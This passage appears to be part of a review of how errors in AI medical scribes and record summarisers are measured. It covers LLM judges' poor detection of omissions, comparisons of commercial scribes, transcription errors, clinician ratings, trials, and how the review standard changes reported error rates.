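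Their main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with half credit for ties. A judge that guessed would get 0.5. One version gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and the same score in 63%, so its paired discrimination was

0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.585

The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

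Even these figures overstate how useful the judges would be, because a clinic has only the scribe's note and no error-free version to compare it with. Suppose a judge gives a complete note 8.4 and the same note 8.1 when the allergy is missing, which ranks the pair correctly. If it gives another patient's complete note 7.9, any cut-off that flags the note with the missing allergy will also flag that complete note. On single notes, the version that was best at telling paired notes apart flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the clean ones.

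Asking a judge to look for omissions can make it flag more texts, whether or not they contain errors. The researchers showed this with 300 MEDEC texts, which contain no omissions. Adding an instruction to check for completeness raised the share of errors caught from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%, and the judge was no better at telling good texts from bad ones.

Using a better model or allowing reasoning before the answer helps with detecting omissions. The eight versions had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let one of them reason, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same prompt and minimal reasoning, flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. But it was much better at detecting added and altered statements, with a paired discrimination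 of 0.96 compared with 0.68 for omissions.

### Missing lines in poems and code

Models also struggle to detect omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, each alongside a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to identify what was missing. A short program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of only 71%.

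The researchers also tested whether three of the models could find inserted lines. In poems, the models had an F1 score of about 99.5% on inserted lines, but between 30% and 74% on missing ones. In code, they scored at least 86% on inserted lines and 29% to 36% on missing ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or a piece of code. Even so, the models were given the complete original, which should make a missing line easy to find.

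Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input an LLM uses. A model can attend to a wrong word, but it has nothing to attend to when a line is missing. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows the model where to look. All the models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may find this task easy. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find omissions in clinical notes, where the same fact may appear in different words and nobody can mark the gaps.

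### Checking the facts one by one

Fox and colleagues tried two ways of giving the judge specific facts to look for, and got better results than with a general question about what was missing.

One is a pipeline in which a model first lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. For the invented consultation, the list should include the rash from penicillin, so the judge only has to check whether the note mentions it.

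The other is a single long prompt, which an automatic search produced by repeatedly rewriting a judge's instructions. It has the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. It gave usable results only when the judge had room to reason. The judge scores the note out of 10 in each of three runs, and the researchers count the note as flagged if most of the scores are below 10.

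| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.67 | 0.98 |

If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission like the planted ones, the pipeline would catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 800. The single prompt would catch about 74 and wrongly flag about 50. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 for the pipeline. But the pipeline names the missing fact, which a clinician can check in seconds. The single prompt gives only a score, such as 9 out of 10, so the clinician has to reread the whole note.

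The pipeline works only because it flags a note when even one critical fact is missing. If it averaged its verdicts instead, one missing fact among 38 would hardly change a note's score. On average, clean notes had 95.3% of their facts and notes with an omission had 92.9%. In a smaller test with the false alarm rate held at 2.1%, the averaged score caught 7.6% of omissions, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

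The pipeline is poor at finding added or altered statements. For example, a note can include an invented examination and still contain every fact on the list. A clinic that used the pipeline would need another checker for these errors.

The test may also be circular, because the researchers built it by listing facts from transcripts, and the pipeline does the same thing. They have some evidence against this. A simpler fact-checking method with different prompts had similar paired discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. But the physician was a co-author, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions matter.

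### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the main statement of a fact is gone but the fact appears in full elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. For example, if a note's allergy section is empty but its plan says "avoid penicillin because of previous rash", the judge misses the omission because it searches the whole note and finds the penicillin reaction in the plan.

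In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full set, the surviving statement was under a different heading, and a doctor who checks only the allergy section before prescribing would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. Arguably, such a note has no omission. If these 57 cases don't count as omissions, the detection rate rises from 24.6% to 30.5% for the pipeline and from 36.9% to 44.1% for the single prompt, but both still miss more than half of the remaining omissions.

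### From planted errors to real notes

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. A panel of AI models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes, and the other 174 had no confirmed errors. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

Real notes leave out many small things, while each note in the planted set is complete except for one omission, so the judges found more to flag in both groups. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. After the researchers chose a stricter cut-off for the single prompt, it caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would likewise have to set its own cut-off using notes that people had already checked.

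### Medical answers marked with a checklist

Several tests of medical chatbots use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. An LLM checks the answer against each item, and the results add up to a score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores fall when an answer contains a planted error. They took OpenAI o3's answers to questions from three such tests and had another model add one of 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or an unsupported second diagnosis.

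In all three tests, the score most often didn't change. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold error in a dose got the same score as the safe version. HealthBench did best of the three, scoring 0.60 on the paired measure that Fox and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5. It has about two items per question, compared with about 11 for HealthBench, so it has fewer chances to cover the fact that changed.

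Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two to each pair, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed on only 69.2% of pairs, mostly because they differed on errors such as false confidence and unnecessary urgency. They were unanimous on wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, yet the rubrics were among the worst at detecting these.

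A rubric helps a judge check whether an expected fact is present, but it doesn't help with an error that nobody expected. Fox and colleagues' pipeline has the same weakness. Farrow and colleagues added a rubric item for each of their error types. The expanded rubric caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the grading model's training data ended.

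They also used a simplified version of SAFE, which checks claims against search results, on 380 pairs in which both answers had the same rubric score. It found and rejected the planted error in about 78% of these pairs, but it also rejected at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of the rejected claims may have been wrong.

### Whether doctors catch planted errors

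Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary-care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors, to edit and send. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. Unlike LLM judges, they weren't noticeably worse at finding omissions than factual errors.

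The pipeline and the single prompt catch a similar share of omissions to Biro and colleagues' physicians, but the comparison favors the two systems because they had the transcript, while the physicians had no source document. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions. In a third study, radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words that researchers had removed from their reports. That task is easier because a missing word often leaves a noticeable gap in the sentence.

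Vendors and hospitals usually rely on the clinician to correct an AI scribe's draft before signing it. If physicians miss most errors in a short message, they will probably miss many in a full clinical note.

### Errors that pass into later summaries

An error that nobody corrects becomes part of the patient's record, where another AI model may read it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how such errors affect later AI-written summaries, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before LLMs were in use. They had one model reword a passage in a patient's notes and then add a diagnosis that the record didn't support, phrased as an open possibility. Other models then summarized each hospital stay from the records with and without the added diagnosis.

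The planted diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the main model's summaries when it often accompanies the patient's actual condition, and in 16.1% when it does not. The difference could be due to chance. For five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. Summaries that included the diagnosis almost always presented it as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed.

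A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automatic evaluator on 22. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses unsupported, because the researchers had chosen them by billing code and some were reasonable possibilities. Seven of those 14 reached the summary. The clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen. The researchers also used fairly small models that they could run on their own computers.

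Standard quality scores didn't detect the planted diagnoses. A faithfulness checker would probably miss them too, because it compares the summary with the record, which now contains them. Someone would have to check the original consultation or test results to find the errors.

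## Tests of AI scribes in simulated and real consultations

An AI scribe combines a language model with a recording app, speech recognition and a note template, and any of these can cause an error. Researchers test whole products in three main ways. Some give the same simulated visit to several scribes, which lets them compare products and count errors because they know exactly what was said. Others run live pilots in which clinicians rate the notes from their own appointments. Pilots show how a scribe performs with real patients, but the results depend on what busy clinicians notice. Still others randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a scribe. This is the best way to find out whether a scribe saves time, but it has so far produced little evidence about accuracy.

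### The same visit given to several products

Biro, who led the experiment on AI-drafted messages described earlier, also tested two commercial scribes with Handley and colleagues (2025) in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the physician's while one of the scribes drafted a note. Two doctors read each script with each product, which produced 44 drafts. The same doctors reviewed the drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them. The products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the mix of errors differed. Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while text that was correct but irrelevant or in the wrong place made up 6% and 25%, respectively.

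In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial products and a free one. They graded each note against a list of details experts thought it needed. On average, the notes left out or got wrong 26.3% of these details. The commercial products averaged between 16.7% and 23.3%, and the free one averaged 46.1%. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven commercial products eight consultations performed by actors and compared the notes with human-checked transcripts.

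| Study | How the team looked for errors | Errors per note | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Doctors who had read the script aloud reviewed the draft | 2.9 on average | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders used a list of required details | About 16 on average | 76% |
| Draper and colleagues | Reviewers compared the note with a transcript | Median of 1 to 6 omissions, depending on the product | 84% |

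Omissions were the most common error for every product in all three studies, but the number of errors per note varied widely. Anderson's team found more than five times as many as Biro's. The visits may have been longer or more detailed, but the list Anderson's graders used probably explains much of the difference. It averaged about 60 details, and graders had to look for every one. A doctor who reads only the draft has to remember what should be there, and Biro and colleagues warn that this will be harder after seeing several more patients.

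Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often serious. In Draper and colleagues' study, four doctors rated each error from 1 to 5, and 18.8% of the hallucinations averaged 4 or more, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. Because omissions were so common, they still made up 60% of the errors at that level. Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern in notes by GPT-4. Anderson and colleagues judged that notes contained an average of three errors that could cause moderate or severe harm. Two products omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor planned immediate admission and a specific antibiotic, but the free product's note listed admission as a possibility and antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

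The products often made different mistakes on the same visit. The five products in Anderson's study all recorded the same 36% of the details correctly and all failed on the same 4%. On the other 60%, some succeeded and others failed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have failed on only about 0.1% of the details, so a few details seem to be hard for any scribe. Errors also depended on the conversation. In Draper and colleagues' study, the median note had no errors for a headache that the doctor clearly diagnosed and five for a rash with an uncertain diagnosis. Four of the seven products added a diagnosis that the doctor had not proposed, all in the same consultation about prostate symptoms.

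A test with few conversations can easily give a misleading result for a product. Ontario's auditor general reviewed a test in which 20 government-approved scribes each processed two simulated conversations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 had some problem with accuracy. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine fabricated information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. But a product that makes such errors in a quarter of its notes has only a 44% chance of showing them in either of two notes, so the other 11 may be no better than the nine.

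Will Falk, a consultant on healthcare AI, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the Ontario test used products from 2024 and that newer ones are better. Testing in Anderson's and Draper's studies ended in early 2025, so their error rates may also be too high for current products. The findings that scribes differ and that a buyer should test them on more than a couple of visits are less likely to be out of date.

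### Scores for overall quality

Many studies score the whole note instead of counting errors, usually with the PDQI-9 (Physician Documentation Quality Instrument). A reader gives the note 1 to 5 points for each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, well synthesised and consistent. The total runs from 9 to 45.

Accuracy is only one of the nine items, so a well-written note with one dangerous error can still score highly. In Anderson and colleagues' test, the product with the lowest error rate (16.7%) averaged 35.0 points, while another with a higher error rate (22.1%) scored higher, averaging 39.4. The difference in points was statistically significant, but the difference in error rates could be due to chance.

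Researchers also change the scale. Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, used a ten-item scale with a maximum of 50, which included freedom from hallucination and from bias. Their average was 36.2, a lower share of the maximum than the 36 out of 45 that Anderson and colleagues reported. The specialists in the simulated visits also described errors that the total can't show. One note listed allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. A neurologist complained that the scribes presented a possible case of multiple sclerosis as a definite one.

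The scores may also be unreliable. The correlation of 0.07 between PDQI-9 ratings, mentioned earlier, predates scribes of this kind, and scribe studies have had milder problems. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the evaluation of Suki's scribe, one of the two cardiology reviewers was a "hard grader" who consistently gave lower scores. This doesn't bias a comparison of AI and human notes if the same two people reviewed both, but it makes scores hard to compare across specialties.

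Using more raters helps. If two single raters' scores have a correlation of r, the average scores of two groups of k raters will have a correlation of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the scores of six raters in each group raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.86, but it raises a correlation of 0.07 only to 0.31. Averaging therefore can't make a scale reliable when raters barely agree on it.

### AI scribes compared with human note-takers

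Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration ran the largest comparison of this kind described here. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary-care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes humans had written, scored them on a ten-item version of the PDQI-9. NEJM Clinician reports that six raters scored each note. The human notes scored higher on average for every visit.

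The size of the gap depended heavily on the sound. Two of the visits featured accents, one featured face masks and one featured background noise, according to NEJM Clinician. The largest gap was in the noisy visit, about back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a news report on the study. A gap that large is unlikely to come from a few strict raters. But it applies to noisy recordings, and an average over these five visits is weak evidence of how the scribes would perform in a quiet office. The human note-takers also worked from recordings, without a patient to look after, so their notes may have been better than the ones they would write in a normal clinic.

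The evaluation of Suki's scribe used 97 recordings of real visits. For each one, a physician who had not been at the visit wrote a note from the same recording and transcript that the scribe used. Reviewers who did not know the source of each note found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Most of the researchers worked for Suki, which had no interest in making its scribe look worse than physicians, so the finding that more of the AI notes contained hallucinations is fairly convincing. The exact rates are less convincing because the team excluded recordings that were too poor to transcribe, which would have favoured the scribe. Also, only five physicians, one per specialty, wrote the human notes, so the 20% may reflect their individual habits.

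The reviewers still preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%. They rated them as more thorough and better organised, but less accurate and much wordier. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* made a smaller comparison, of 18 pairs of notes, and reported an average score of 37.06 out of 40 for the AI notes and 34.6 for clinicians' usual notes, the opposite of Reddy's result. Yet the AI notes scored about 0.15 points lower than the human ones on accuracy in both this study and Suki's. On thoroughness, they scored 0.61 points higher here and 0.43 higher in Suki's. Whether AI or human notes score higher overall can depend on how many items on the scale measure completeness and how many measure brevity or accuracy.

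### Errors that enter before the note is written

An AI scribe turns sound into text before it writes the note. Suppose the patient in the invented consultation reports a rash from penicillin, and the speech recognition writes "penicillamine", a different drug. The note then records an allergy to penicillamine. A checker that compares the note with the scribe's own transcript will find no mismatch, so only listening to the recording or asking the patient can reveal the error. Studies that give a language model a clean written transcript also miss these errors, because they skip speech recognition.

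*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) showed that OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition system, sometimes added whole phrases and sentences that nobody had said, especially in recordings with long silences.

Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, measured how often ordinary mistakes change the meaning. They had Google's NotebookLM, a general-purpose tool, transcribe 12 visits between medical students and an actor playing the patient. In a short trial beforehand, NotebookLM had made far fewer word errors than two transcription products. Two physicians prepared and checked the correct transcripts by hand. On average, NotebookLM left out 51 of a visit's 2,226 words, replaced 22 and added 9, for a word error rate of 3.7%. These mistakes changed the meaning in 19 places per visit.

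Medical terms accounted for 15% of the word errors but 42% of the changes in meaning, and the tool got drug names such as atorvastatin and lisinopril wrong. Adding the expected medical terms to the prompt made no difference. The tool got 7.2% of the patients' words wrong, compared with 1.9% of the students'. About five times per visit, it changed the meaning by attributing words to the wrong speaker. Better microphones reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. All 12 visits followed one scenario, so the rates may differ for other complaints.

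An AI scribe can produce more unsafe outputs even when its overall word error rate barely rises. *Beyond WER* (2026) tested scribes on pairs of recordings that were identical except for added background noise. Steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe outputs, according to *Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post by Praxis EMR, which sells medical-record software.

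Many transcription errors never reach the note. Anderson and colleagues compared transcripts from the four commercial products with professional ones and found an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note. Only 19.5% did, or roughly three per visit. The researchers suggest that the language model corrects some mistakes from context. It may also omit the affected passage. Since the notes had far more than three errors each, most note errors probably arose after transcription. In *The Third Listener* (2026), SmarterArticles describes one such error from Fox and colleagues' audit. A clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the splint as applied. A check against the transcript could catch that error, because the transcript includes the change of mind.

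### Clinicians who rate their own notes

In a live pilot, the clinician who saw the patient usually judges the note. The clinician may remember things that no recording shows, but normally has no transcript to compare the note with and has other patients waiting.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot that found omissions in 18% of drafts, shows how selective such ratings can be. The 31 physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, which produced 7,545 notes for them in two months. The organisers asked each physician to rate 20 notes, but most rated fewer. They rated 356 notes in total, or 4.7% of those produced.

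This selection could bias the results in either direction. Volunteers may like the technology and forgive its mistakes, or speak in a way that suits it. Physicians probably skipped the survey on their busiest days, when long, complicated visits would have been most likely to cause errors. But an especially bad note may prompt a physician to fill in the form. Without an independent check of some unrated notes, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

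Hurried review mostly pushes the figures down. Physicians rated the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the physicians in this pilot noticed important omissions in a third of the drafts that had them, the true share would be 54%, not the reported 18%. That is only an illustration, and the survey's definition of an omission pushes the figure up. It counted anything the physician would have included, so some of the reported omissions may have been matters of taste.

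How much physicians edit notes is a poor substitute for their ratings. Of the notes with editing data, they left 14.9% unchanged, but a physician may leave a note unchanged because it is perfect or because they haven't read it. Some physicians changed an average of 1.9% of the words and others 69.3%. This gap more likely reflects differences in personal style and specialty than a thirtyfold difference in errors.

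Surveys that ask about a scribe's errors in general rely even more on memory. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of these users, 32% said errors occurred often or always, but 55% rated the output better than standard notes. Both can be true if the errors are mostly small and easy to correct, or if standard notes also have many gaps. Nobody examined the notes, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

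### Trials that measure time and burnout

Lukac and colleagues ran a randomised trial comparing two AI scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with a control group. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial registration, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, lists 238 participants and says the main data collection ran from November 2024 to January 2025. According to *Ambient AI Tools*, an online guide to these products, the trial covered 72,000 visits. Nabla reduced documentation time by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX Copilot produced no statistically significant improvement.

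Random assignment makes this good evidence about time, because it removes the effect of enthusiasts volunteering. The evidence doesn't show which product made fewer errors. Time savings are also a slightly ambiguous sign of quality, since a doctor who skims the draft saves more time than one who corrects it. To compare error rates, researchers would have to record visits in both groups and check all the notes against the recordings. This would take many hours of reading, as well as extra equipment and consent, because doctors who work without a scribe don't normally record their visits.

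Studies without random assignment also often focus more on clinicians' time and burnout than on accuracy. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who used the scribe Abridge for three months. Frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, a drop of 21%. The share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians used the scribe to produce more than 25,600 notes, but the study's evidence on accuracy came from their ratings of 494 of them, or about 2%. They gave one of the top two marks for accuracy to 86.6% of these notes, and for thoroughness to 82.5%. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a clinician who overlooks an invented finding may still rate the note as accurate.

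### Errors that patients find

Nearly all the studies above examine draft notes. Patients see the notes after a clinician has had the chance to correct them, so their complaints can reveal uncorrected errors.

In July 2026, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which combines a representative poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. One patient, a healthcare professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. At the end of August, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported more of the watchdog's examples. One patient's test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null". Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name.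 A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These stories show that serious errors can be missed when a clinician reviews the note. They can't show how often this happens, because people with a complaint are more likely to write in and most patients never check their records. Patients may also not know that a scribe was involved. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of one being used. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes.

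### A tool that summarises the existing record

Some hospital software summarizes a patient's existing record rather than a conversation. Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated one such tool, built into the widely used Epic record system, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) is based on their 2026 preprint. The figure in its title comes from an automatic checker, which flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinated, or about seven flagged claims per summary.

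The checker had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims in a test, but the test covered only 295 claims from five summaries. Hallucinations are also uncommon, so even this low rate of disagreement could make the measured hallucination rate substantially wrong. If the checker disagreed with physicians equally often on the other summaries, the true hallucination rate could be as low as about 8.7%, with every disagreement a false alarm, or as high as about 14.8%, with every disagreement a missed hallucination. Five summaries are also too few to show whether the checker works equally well for different kinds of patients.

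The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat a great deal, so a summary can leave out most of them without losing anything important. The 5.8% therefore doesn't measure omissions, though Yesil Science calls it "cherry-picking". A stronger sign of trouble is that the tool often gave different results for the same patient. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning, so a physician who has carefully checked one summary would have to check the next version too.

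## How the review standard changes the reported error rate

In the invented consultation, the doctor thought the cause was "possibly acid reflux", and the scribe wrote "Diagnosis: acid reflux". One reviewer might mark that as an error because the doctor wasn't sure, while another might accept it because doctors often write notes that way. The review standard tells reviewers what to count as an error, and few studies measure how much their results depend on it. Fox and colleagues measured this in their audit of three commercial scribes. In the same sample of notes, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the reviewer's instructions.

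### How the audit counted errors

The audit used 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated visits to American clinics, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

AI models did nearly all the checking. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript 12 times. In each of 11 searches, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or left and right mixed up, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review.

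Claude Opus 5, again, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of the 5,898 possible errors, with instructions to reject any for which they could defend a rejection. Both upheld 423 and both rejected 4,663. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 on which they disagreed and upheld 195, bringing the total upheld to 618. At least one of these errors appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The searches and reviews cost about $530, so other groups could afford to repeat them.

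The overall error rate depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes from the British recordings, but in 13.5% of the notes from ten scenarios written by someone who didn't know what errors the team was looking for.

The researchers did not test a product of their own, so they had no reason to favour one scribe over another. But Composo's evaluation business benefits from evidence that scribes make errors and that vendors' error rates are hard to interpret. The researchers have published every prompt and verdict, but not the notes or the product names, because the products' terms of service restrict republication. Nobody else can therefore check the results for each scribe.

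### What the scribes got wrong

The five largest groups of errors account for more than half of the 618 findings. Several searches often found the same error, so the table also gives the researchers' estimate of how many distinct errors each group contains.

| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
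| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 13 | A telephone call produces a list of examination findings |

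One of the most dangerous errors was in the note from a consultation about chest pain. The patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The test setup probably inflated the counts in some error groups. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would normally have the patient's name and sex, and it could legitimately turn "yesterday" into a date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. A connected scribe's rate could differ from 24.8%, because it might also avoid other errors or make new ones when the record and the conversation disagree.

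An AI model graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The models had already discarded most of the less important errors, so this doesn't show that three-quarters of all scribe errors are critical.

Errors appeared in 21.3% of one product's notes, 40.4% of another's and 42.3% of the third's. The product with the lowest rate was given written transcripts, while the other two were given audio recordings, so its lower rate may only reflect an easier task. The ranking of the other two reverses when invented identities and dates are excluded.

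### What clinicians made of the findings

A physician who had designed the audit and a second clinician with no other involvement in it checked samples of the findings. Each received some findings that the models had upheld and some that they had rejected, without knowing which were which. The rejected findings all came from a group of 1,697 that the models had rejected despite rating them highly important.

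| Clinician | Upheld errors judged genuine | Rejected errors judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Physician who designed the audit | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The results for the upheld errors suggest that few of the 618 are false alarms. The results for the rejected ones suggest that the models rejected many real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 errors they saw, and they may have been inclined to agree with anything flagged. The researchers could have tested for this by including some flagged errors they knew to be false, but they didn't.

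### The same errors under different instructions

Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the proposed errors, in 115 of the notes, again with a more lenient instruction. They kept the notes, transcripts and settings the same.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to refute each proposed error if it could, and reject it if in doubt. It also had to reject any proposed error that was only a paraphrase, a standard abbreviation, a normal convention of note-writing or a justified clinical inference, or that was clinically unimportant. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

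| Reviewer | Errors upheld | Share of 1,295 | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tie-breaker, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of upheld errors by 8.5. GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tie-breaker to Claude Opus 5 made little difference. A study that uses a panel of AI reviewers can therefore still get a result that depends mostly on a few sentences in the prompt.

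Under the lenient instruction, Claude upheld every error that the strict panel had upheld, plus 889 more. The two standards therefore differed only in how clear an error had to be to count. The biggest change was for text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel upheld 4.3% of errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is worth moving, but a reviewer told to look for excuses can easily say that it does no harm.

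A change of standard can also alter comparisons between products. Under the strict standard, the panel upheld a share of proposed errors 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient standard, the share was only 1.2 times as high, and a different product came last. A buyer who relies on a poorly chosen standard may therefore rank the products incorrectly.

The review standard may also explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the audit's findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier scribe audits. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed errors from the search for invented content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but they have to use judgement to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note.

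To find out why the panel had rejected so many omissions, the researchers had GPT-5.5 reread 40 of them. It considered 17 unimportant and nine unnecessary in that kind of note. In ten cases the fact was elsewhere in the note, which the panel had accepted as good enough. GPT-5.5 thought the panel should have upheld only three, and the physician who had designed the audit disagreed about all three.

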